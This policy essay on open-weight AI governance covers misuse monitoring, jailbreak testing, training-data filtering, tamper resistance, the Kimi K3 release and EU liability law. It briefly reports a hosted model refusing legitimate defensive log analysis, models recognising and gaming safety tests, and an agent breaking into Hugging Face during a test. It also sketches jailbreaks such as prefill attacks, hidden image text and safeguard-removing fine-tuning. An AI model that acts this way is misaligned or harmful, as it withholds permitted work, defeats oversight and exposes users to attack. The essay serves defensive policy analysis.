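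Someone who runs a model at home to plan a crime has good reason to hide it and will not report that the model helped, and neither the developer nor a hosting company has a log of the conversation. Because almost none of the resulting harms are reported, the number of reports will stay close to zero even if misuse becomes common, so a lack of reports is not evidence that misuse is rare.

Drugs that people abuse provide some evidence of how long hidden use can escape notice. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives the median time from launch to the first report as 5.5 years for slimming drugs withdrawn because of heart damage and 15 years for those withdrawn because of abuse. Concealment may explain only part of the gap, since the drugs also worked differently, and those with quicker reports may have reached the market when monitoring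 was better.

Police may discover misuse when they find a model and its conversations on a suspect's computer, so the Code's instruction to review police reports is useful. However, this evidence arrives after a crime or an arrest, and it depends on investigators recording which model the suspect used.

### Testing in place of reports

Researchers can reproduce a jailbreak on demand, which gives AI monitoring an advantage over drug monitoring. A doctor who suspects that a drug caused liver failure can rarely justify rechallenge, which means giving the drug to the patient again, but a researcher can submit a suspicious image to a private copy of the model 200 times without endangering anyone, provided the answers stay secure. Balendran and colleagues treat such reproducibility tests as the counterpart of rechallenge. They also suggest removing or changing one component at a time to see which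 one caused the failure.

Testing also provides the total number of attempts, which reports lack. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the estimated success rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 21%. In the invented database, 30 of 200 reports also concerned the problem, but those figures gave only its share of complaints. Testers can then change the typeface, language or layout to find out whether the image belongs to a wider class. They can also discard false reports, which matters if anyone can submit one.

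Each month, a public body or research institute could download the most popular open-weight models and derivatives and run a library of known attacks against them. The prefill study by Struppek and colleagues, which covered 50 models, suggests that this is practical. Open weights make the task easier because testers do not need the developer's permission, and a result remains valid for any identical copy run under the same settings. By contrast, the company behind a hosted model can change it between tests.

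Testers who have the weights can also modify the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* treats audits with full access as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, because testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot measure what a modified model could do. Auditors with full access can estimate what misusers might achieve, which reporting systems are unlikely to reveal.

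Testing also has limits. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, so a clean result is never conclusive. Testers may also miss a class of attack that nobody has imagined, and they cannot count the people an attack has harmed. Reports are most useful for filling these gaps. One well-documented case from a clinic can reveal a new attack, which testers can then measure on hundreds of models without waiting for other clinics to report it.

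Drug and device regulators also use an intermediate method called active surveillance. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative, announced in 2007, searches electronic health data for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports. Hosting companies and large deployers could search their logs for a newly discovered attack and share the counts, if their privacy obligations allowed it. They also know how many requests they handled, so they could calculate a rate, though it would not cover private copies of the model. Building a network to share these counts would take time. Holtzman and Redberg note that the FDA's equivalent for devices dates from 2016 but did not begin monitoring its first two products until December 2024.

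### Generic drugs as a model for derivatives

When monitoring or testing reveals a flaw in a model, its derivatives may have the same flaw. Drug law deals with a similar problem in generics, which are other companies' copies of a brand-name drug. US law generally requires a generic to carry the same safety information as the original, so if a new warning about liver damage is added to the original's label, the generics' labels must include it too. Manufacturers of generics must also report adverse events, so evidence from every version can contribute to the warning.

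A model hub could apply this rule to model cards. Hugging Face already lets the publisher of a derivative name the base model in a field on the card. If Moonshot added a warning about a jailbreak class to the card for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the hub could display it on the page of every derivative that names Kimi K3.1 Pro as its base. A publisher who had removed the flaw through further training could add test results as evidence. This would take less work than writing separate notices for each derivative, and the warning would reach anyone who visited the page before downloading.

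The comparison with generics is imperfect. A generic drug must contain the same active ingredient as the original and deliver it to the body in an equivalent way, whereas people make derivatives to change the model, and the changes can add flaws. The inherited warning should therefore be a minimum, and publishers would still need to test their own versions.

US drug law also shows why publishers of derivative models should be free to add their own warnings. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue generic drug manufacturers under state law for inadequate warnings, because federal law did not let those manufacturers strengthen the label by themselves. Requiring derivatives to copy the original model card exactly could likewise free their publishers from responsibility for inadequate warnings.

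If the labels of derivatives follow the original's, someone also has to keep the original label up to date. When a brand-name drug leaves the market, the labels of its generics can become outdated. The same problem would be common with AI models, since developers move on to new ones quickly and some delete the old pages, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The hub would then have to preserve the card and accept corrections from outside researchers, or the derivatives would keep displaying only what the developer knew when it stopped updating the card.

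## The case for settling safety before release

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, but it can't recall them once people have copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Supporters of the fourth of the five views therefore want developers to settle whether a model is safe before anyone can download it.

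Recalls, notices and monitoring can all reduce harm among good-faith deployers, but a misuser can ignore them. For misuse, the release is therefore the last point at which anyone controls the model. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a serious flaw turns up after release, and that it causes harm at a steady rate *h* for the *t* months in which people can exploit it:

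Expected harm = p × h × t

If a company fixes its hosted model in two weeks, *t* is about 0.5 months. If copies of an open-weight model stay in use for two years, *t* is 24 months and the expected harm is 48 times as large. The real difference is probably smaller, because some deployers will replace the model and an old model adds little danger once more capable ones are free to download. The argument is therefore strongest for a model with a harmful capability that no earlier open-weight model had.

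Holding a model back also deprives researchers and companies of its use. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm. The report recommends no particular policy, so it does not endorse control before release. But the dilemma is different for open-weight models because their release can't be reversed. A government can wait for evidence about a hosted model and still have the developer fix it, whereas evidence about an open-weight model may arrive too late for the government to do much.

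### Who would decide, and on what evidence

Özcan and colleagues reject a simple choice between open and closed. They want the degree of access to depend on how well a developer has demonstrated that its model is safe. They don't number the tiers, but their proposal implies four levels:

| Access | What outsiders get | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights | Most models, including many already published |
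| Verified access | Vetted researchers can download the weights | Models above a risk threshold that have a clear scientific benefit |
| Sandbox | Researchers can experiment with the model but never hold the weights | Models that are useful to study but too risky to hand over |
| No release | Nothing | Models that no form of access makes safe enough |

Verified access borrows from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which checks researchers before giving them data. The method has failed once for model weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. A sandbox avoids this risk because the files stay with the developer.

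Under the proposal, government bodies such as the UK's AISI would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. The developer would then make a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to support precise claims about the model. The proposal would rely on common standards at first, so a developer that ignored them would face no penalty unless governments wrote them into law.

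Özcan and colleagues do not say at what capability level open release should stop, which is the hardest part of the problem. Companies' own rules suggest one answer. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This kind of threshold suits open weights because it is based on what a model can do when it complies, and developers have to assume that misusers will get past refusals.

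### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Besides full-access audits, the UK AI Security Institute singles out the choice of training data as a technique. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious, a jailbreak cannot extract the method from it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Its filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms taken from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier could then check only the rest for dangerous content, which kept filtering below 1% of the computation used for training. For the main training data, the researchers took the more cautious option of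 removing every document that the first stage had flagged, about 8.4% of the total.

The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapons maker would need. In the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their performance in other subjects did not measurably drop. The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences that developers add after training.

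That is impressive compared with other defences, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think someone misusing the model would have more trouble finding good training text, since the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether this would be a serious obstacle.

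A filtered model can also use information from the prompt that it never learned in training. When the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well. Filtering is therefore a weak defence against someone who already has the right document and wants help understanding it. A vision-language model could presumably use a photograph of the page in the same way, although the experiment used only text.

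Filtering training data limits what a jailbreak can unlock but does not prevent the jailbreak. It helps when the harm depends on specialised knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it does not reliably stop a model from producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Nor would it stop someone from tricking a clinic's assistant into revealing a patient's details.

Filtering has had mixed results with larger models. Casper and colleagues cite work that found it ineffective on gpt-oss, and they list filtering across languages and kinds of data as an unsolved problem. The developer of a multimodal model would also have to find dangerous diagrams, scanned pages and recorded lectures, which a keyword search would miss unless software first converted them to text. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like *Deep Ignorance* for images or audio.

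The need to settle safety before release is clearest for image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Removing abuse images from the training data may not be enough to prevent this, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately.

### Training meant to resist tampering

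Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. In circuit breaking, developers train the model so that harmful requests scramble its internal processing, while harmless requests produce the same activity as before. This acts on jailbreaks more directly than filtering does, because the model fails to give a coherent answer even if the attacker gets past its refusals.

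In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information in the prompt, which filtering had failed to do. Combining the two methods protected against several attacks better than either did alone. However, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company that adapts a protected model to its own documents could lose that protection without noticing. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant document.

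Tamper-resistance methods have a poor record overall. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tamper resistance may discourage casual misuse for now, but a developer could not responsibly base a release decision on it.

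### Testing a model after harmful fine-tuning

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model as a well-equipped misuser might. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers gave the model access to a web browser and trained it to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on exercises in breaking into practice systems.

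The altered version of gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety rules. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capability. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

A test like this is better evidence for a release decision than any attack success rate. The testers assume that every safeguard will fail, so they don't have to predict which jailbreaks people will discover later. The test can still underestimate the danger, because another team might find a better way to train the model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Since gpt-oss handles only text, its results do not show what images or audio might add to the danger.

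OpenAI also judged its own product, and one of its two comparisons was with models whose weights were already public. A developer can reasonably argue that a model adds little danger if equally capable weights are already available. But if each new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total danger keeps growing. A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's "High" level, does not have this problem.

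### Staged release and Kimi K3

In a staged release, the developer offers a hosted model before it publishes the weights. Outsiders can attack the finished model in the meantime, and the developer can repair or retrain it. Of the measures discussed here, staged release is the most likely to reveal new jailbreaks while the developer can still fix them for everyone. It works only if the developer is willing to postpone the next stage.

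Kimi K3 shows what can happen when safety isn't settled before release. Moonshot AI opened hosted access to the model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that understands text, images and video. It reports dozens of benchmark results but no safety tests.

On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their findings on the hosted model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Its cyber abilities were well short of those of the best closed models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in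 Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so on about 20.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

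Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July as planned (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download them half an hour beforehand, according to a Chinese newspaper report (李, 2026, *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*). Nebius, Baseten, Fireworks and other infrastructure companies had the model running on their systems the same day.

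The capability results were more relevant to the decision to publish than the weak safeguards, since anyone with the weights could have removed strong safeguards. Those results were not alarming enough to make the release clearly wrong. A rule against releasing open-weight models more capable than the best closed models would have allowed it, while a rule against releasing any open-weight model that can complete a network attack by itself might not have. The weak safeguards mattered more to companies that planned to host the model, which had four days' warning that they would need their own filters.

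No outside body had the authority to apply either rule. AISI and CAISI could test the model but not delay it, and the European Commission's power to restrict or recall models took effect on 2 August, six days too late. Moonshot could have waited, but it had already put a countdown on the model's download page. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a copy of that page from about seven hours before the deadline, shows that 1,821 people had signed up for an alert. Announcing a release date before the tests are finished makes it embarrassing for a developer to act on a bad result.

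The hosted stage was better than an immediate release because it gave the public an independent assessment before the weights came out. But it lasted just 11 days. In that time, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and no public study of image or video jailbreaks against Kimi K3 appears to have come out. A more useful staged release would name the tests in advance, state which results would stop publication, and set the release date only after the results were in.

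### What Moonshot changed for the next model

Moonshot took more care with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), it removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice environments but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

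The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model still roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Removing the data may have made the model less capable than it would otherwise have been, but only Moonshot could compare it with a version trained on all the data. The most likely explanation for the result is that a model good at writing and repairing software can also learn to attack it. Casper and colleagues had listed such overlapping skills as an open question for filtering.

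Moonshot's standard is also weak. It allows a developer to publish any capability that a closed model already has, even though the closed model's owner can block users and repair jailbreaks. The hosted stage also did not reveal the prefill attack in time. FAR.AI published its findings four days after TechNode reported the release.

### US proposals to block a dangerous model

A government with the power to block a release could have acted on the Kimi K3 findings. Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US rules on releasing open weights in July 2025. Proposals from late 2026 would let the federal government block a dangerous model. For open weights, that power would have to apply before the first download, and the law would have to treat free publication as a release.

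Whether a safety law covers open-weight models depends on its wording, as two earlier bills show. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from making a very large model available if it created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. That rule would have fully covered open weights. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down the copies of their models under their control, which would not have affected copies that people had downloaded. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have required developers to join a government testing programme before deploying their most advanced models, and it counted an open release as deployment.

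American law also has limited reach over a Chinese developer. The US government could order Hugging Face, an American company, not to host a model, but people could still download it from a Chinese hub such as ModelScope. China could stop Moonshot more directly. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*. Those rules could limit open-weight releases if the authorities treated posting weights online as an export.

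### Objections to control before release

Tests before release will miss some flaws, and they may be getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. This is a serious problem for reviewers who hope to find every jailbreak in advance, but less so for those who assume that jailbreaks will succeed and ask what harm could follow. Assessing that harm before release protects mainly against misuse, however. A shop's AI assistant can be tricked into granting a refund even if its model has little knowledge of weapons, so the shop will still need warnings and fixes after release.

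Another objection is that restraint by one developer achieves little if others publish similar models. Özcan and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4 with DeepSeek's updated R1. Anthropic kept Opus 4 closed under its strictest protections to date, while DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which scored higher on a general capability index. The index did not measure weapons knowledge, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but the example shows how uneven the standards are.

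The best reply is that delay has value. If Moonshot had held Kimi K3 back, misusers would have had to use GLM-5.2 until another developer caught up, and companies would have had that time to repair their software. This reply is convincing for the few developers whose open-weight models lead the field, but holding back a model no better than one already available protects almost nobody.

Critics also worry that review before release would favour large companies, which can afford the tests and the lawyers. A threshold based on capability would reduce this problem, because small developers rarely train the most dangerous models. Public institutes could also run and pay for the tests. Derivatives are harder to handle, because a small team could push a permitted model over the threshold by fine-tuning it, and reviewing every derivative would put a heavy burden on the developers with the fewest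 resources.

The power to approve releases could also be used for purposes other than safety. Özcan and colleagues expect that the United States might encourage open weights in general but keep its most advanced models closed as national security assets. They accept that some models may become too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access. Verified access would help some researchers, but a university might have to ask a company for permission before examining that company's safety claims.

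## The case for keeping weights open and regulating their use

The damage a jailbreak does depends on what the model has permission to do. A doctored photograph can cost a shop money if the shop's assistant can issue refunds by itself, but it produces only a strange draft if the assistant is limited to drafting replies for an employee. Supporters of the fifth view conclude that developers should stay free to publish weights and that the law should impose duties on the people who use them.

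A business that builds a product on a model meets most of the conditions for a remedy. Regulators can find it, it usually wants its safeguards to work, and a court can order it to act. Even when nobody knows how to repair the weights, the business can limit what the model does.

### Marginal risk

The case for open weights relies on the idea of marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other open models:

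Marginal risk = harm with the model available − harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people try to break into company networks in a year, and 50 succeed with existing tools. A new open-weight model comes out, all 1,000 use it, and 54 succeed. Police would find that the model was used in all 54 break-ins, but its marginal risk is the four additional ones.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied this test in a 2024 report on open weights. The report's *Public Safety* chapter found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. NTIA noted that a weapons maker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. It was unsure about cyberattacks, partly because attackers could already download free hacking tools. The report recommended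 that the government monitor open weights rather than restrict them.

The finding on weapons is now out of date, because in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. US policy still favoured open weights, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish them. The proposals of late 2026 to block dangerous models would clearly change that policy.

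Closed models are also a weaker baseline than supporters of open weights often assume. Claude Mythos 5 is about as good at cyberattacks as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is an alternative for a misuser only to the extent that it would help them. Closed models have failed too: *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. That model is old, and FAR.AI's estimates suggest that the best closed models have become much harder to jailbreak.

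A newly found jailbreak can have low marginal risk even when the model's own marginal risk is high. Someone who has the weights and wants to misuse the model hardly needs a new jailbreak, and any danger from the model itself existed before the jailbreak was found.

The comparison with search engines hardly applies to an attack on a business. A clinic's patient records can't be found through a search engine, so a jailbreak that extracts them from the clinic's assistant accounts for all of the harm. But the attack works only because the clinic gave the assistant access to those records, and the clinic can revoke that access.

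### What open weights offer defenders

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test and obtained some datasets and credentials. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, so it did not have to send the logs or the stolen credentials to another company.

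In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, takes the incident as evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. He accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but he compares a model to a hammer, whose effects depend more on the user than on the maker, and wants more emphasis on responsible use. He also quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, as saying he sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely. Sacks's argument is about competition and refusals, and has little bearing on whether releasing weights is safe.

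The incident supports part of Ng's case. A closed-model company could have solved the refusal problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the company the logs. However, GLM-5.2 was also the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time. Attackers could download it as easily as Hugging Face did, so one incident isn't enough to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights.

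Open weights help research and auditing. NTIA notes that academics and non-profits can study them without having a large model of their own, and that outsiders can check a developer's safety claims. FAR.AI's study of prefill attacks on 50 open-weight models is an example of this outside research. Businesses can also fit safeguards to their own products. For example, a company building a therapy chatbot can filter out harmful mental health advice that the original developer never considered.

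Gomes adds that restricting open weights may move risky activity where nobody can observe it. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries have specialised AI chips. Much of the world must therefore choose between adapting an open model and depending on a foreign service. If governments block open models, users may turn to unofficial copies or to suppliers under weaker rules.

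The evidence for this displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. Both examples show people evading restrictions, but not restrictions on weights. A closer parallel is the US attempt in the 1990s to limit exports of strong encryption, which failed because people could copy the code. Gomes accepts that access limits can still reduce risk for models with extreme capabilities.

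### How a business can contain a jailbroken model

A company that puts a vision-language model into a product can start by screening uploaded images. Software can extract any text from an image, including pale or tiny text, and check it together with the typed message. A guard model can do part of this work. Screening will miss some attacks, so the company also has to plan for jailbreaks that succeed.

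A company that deploys a vulnerable model can limit the harm from a jailbreak by restricting what the model can access and output. For example, a program that reads payslips might let the model open one image at a time, with no access to other customers' files, and pass on only a name, an employer and a monthly income. Ordinary code rejects anything that does not fit those fields. An attacker who takes complete control of the model can then do little more than enter a false income, which they could also do by forging the payslip. The jailbreak therefore adds almost no risk in that product, even though the attack success rate may be 100%.

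Restricting what a model can do works best for narrow tasks. A general assistant that answers questions, searches files and sends email needs the freedom that an attacker wants to exploit. The company can require an employee to approve such an assistant's payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, though employees who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

Other defences act where the harm would occur, whichever model the attacker used. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, banks can delay suspicious payments, and software companies can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Governments can require or fund these measures without knowing who has a copy of which model.

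### A lender that reads customers' documents

Suppose a lender in the EU asks loan applicants to photograph their payslips, and reads the photos with a program from a small European company. This company, the adapter, fine-tuned an open-weight vision-language model and sells the result under its own name. The developer of the original model is outside Europe and gives the weights away. Researchers then report that faint writing in an image can override the model's instructions. An applicant submits a photo containing such writing, and the program, which can search the lender's files, prints another applicant's bank details.

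| Party | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | The images it accepts, the files the program can reach and the use of the output | Cut access to other files, search past uploads for the attack, tell the adapter and deal with the data breach |
| Adapter | The fine-tuned weights and the program around them | Test its own version, warn its customers and supply an update with tighter limits |
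| Developer | The original weights and their model card | Publish a warning, and corrected weights if it can make them |

The lender can act fastest and do the most good, since removing the program's access to other files would have prevented the leak. It also has the strongest legal duty. Whether the model is open or closed, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the lender to protect applicants' data, report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and compensate people for harm caused by the lender's violations.

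A weakness of regulating use is that the lender may know much less about the model than the developer does, and may not hear about the research at all. This approach therefore still depends on somebody publishing a clear notice.

### Who counts as the provider under the AI Act

The AI Act gives most duties to the provider of an AI system. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The adapter is therefore the provider of the payslip reader, and the lender is a deployer. If the lender had built the reader itself from downloaded weights, it would be both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes using it oneself. The original developer is the provider of only the model.

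How much this matters depends on whether the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. A program that only copies figures from a payslip probably falls outside the category.

Another company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. If the lender starts using the payslip reader to score applicants, the lender becomes the provider. Under the draft guidelines, the adapter also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude credit scoring if its advertising promotes that use.

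Under EU rules, the provider of a high-risk AI system must make it resistant to attack, monitor it after sale and correct faults. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and alert the provider if it appears to pose a serious risk. These rules would be well suited to dealing with a new class of jailbreaks, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

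The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency requirements. It also exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from supplying technical documentation to companies that build on them. A company that adapts such a model could therefore be responsible for it without being entitled to technical documentation from its developer.

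Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards will rarely count as the provider of a new model, because the Commission's threshold is based on computing power. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, since the most dangerous modifications need very little computation. The rules for high-risk systems partly fill the gap because they depend on a system's purpose and compliance instead.

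### What the Product Liability Directive changes

People injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date settled by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).

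Protection will start at different times because each country has to pass its own law. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, according to an updated version of LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025). Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

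The start date also makes it unclear which rules cover many existing models. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the market in November 2026, so its weights may still fall under the old directive, which did not clearly cover software. A company that sells a new product containing the model after 9 December would be liable for that product, including any defective components.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business, such as a model's adapter, builds such software into its product, an injured person can claim from the business but not from the software's author. The original developer's position is as uncertain as it is under the Cyber Resilience Act, because giving away weights to attract customers may count as commercial and a bare weights file may not count as software.

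Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue an update, but a manufacturer may have to pay for harm that an update would have prevented.

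An open-weight developer can always publish a corrected version of its model but can't install it for users. The directive excuses manufacturers when owners fail to install an update, so a developer that publishes a correction should be in a much better legal position than one that does nothing, though no court has yet ruled on this.

In many jailbreak cases the defence would not apply, because the weakness was already in the weights at release. The manufacturer would have to show instead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available. That argument is implausible for writing hidden in images, which researchers have known about for years, but it may work for a new class of attack.

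Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Unless safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Developers of open-weight models expect people to fine-tune them, so ordinary fine-tuning may not count as substantial. Removing the safeguards very likely would, unless the developer had planned for it. Modifiers can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they did not affect, but this is hard when fine-tuning has changed parameters throughout the model.

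Several other rules favour the injured person. A manufacturer remains fully liable even if an attacker exploited the flaw. It can't avoid liability just by warning of the dangers, even in a candid model card. A disclaimer in a licence has no effect on an injured person's claim. If the technical evidence is too complex, a court can presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely.

None of this would help the applicant whose bank details leaked. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not breaches of privacy, discrimination or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which will have to pay for physical injuries but not for lost money. The applicant would have to rely on the GDPR, and someone wrongly refused a loan might have to prove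 fault under national law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

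### When the product is a medical device

If the adapter also sells a version that reads photographed medication lists and recommends doses, that version is a medical device under EU law because the adapter intends it for treatment, and the adapter is its manufacturer. The developer of the original weights is not the manufacturer unless it markets the model for a medical purpose.

If faint writing in a photograph can change the dose a program recommends, the company that adapted the model for that program must carry out the recall or other corrective action, even though it didn't train the original model. It must inform the authorities and send hospitals a field safety notice. It is well placed to do this because it knows which hospitals bought the program and which version each one runs. The developer of the original model has no such customer list, which is why open weights are so difficult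 to recall.

The adapter's quickest response would be to turn off photo input and have staff type in the list. Replacing the underlying model would take longer, because the adapter would have to show that the new model is also safe for recommending doses and might need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. If a wrong dose injured a patient, the new liability rules would apply in full, since they cover personal injury.

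Medical AI will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2028. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices to the part of the Act where those rules would not apply directly, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. In *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies, says it expects a single assessment to cover both the AI Act and the medical device rules.

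Medical device law applies to software only when someone intends it for a medical purpose. A clinic that uses a general model to sort scanned letters is probably not using a medical device. If a doctor asks the same model about a dose, there may be no device manufacturer to organise a recall, and the clinic is responsible for stopping that use.

### Misusers with private copies

The main objection to regulating use is that someone can misuse a private copy of a model without going through any regulated business. Nobody screens the images, limits the model's access or keeps a log. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, and product liability will not deter a person planning a crime. Gomes, who favours open weights, concedes that liability does not address non-commercial misuse.

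Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips. New chips would record large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and lose some of their abilities if they failed to check in with an authority. These controls might reveal a large operation in a data centre, but would do little about someone running a compressed model on an ordinary computer. Existing chips without the controls would also remain in use for years. Gomes acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to shut down computing.

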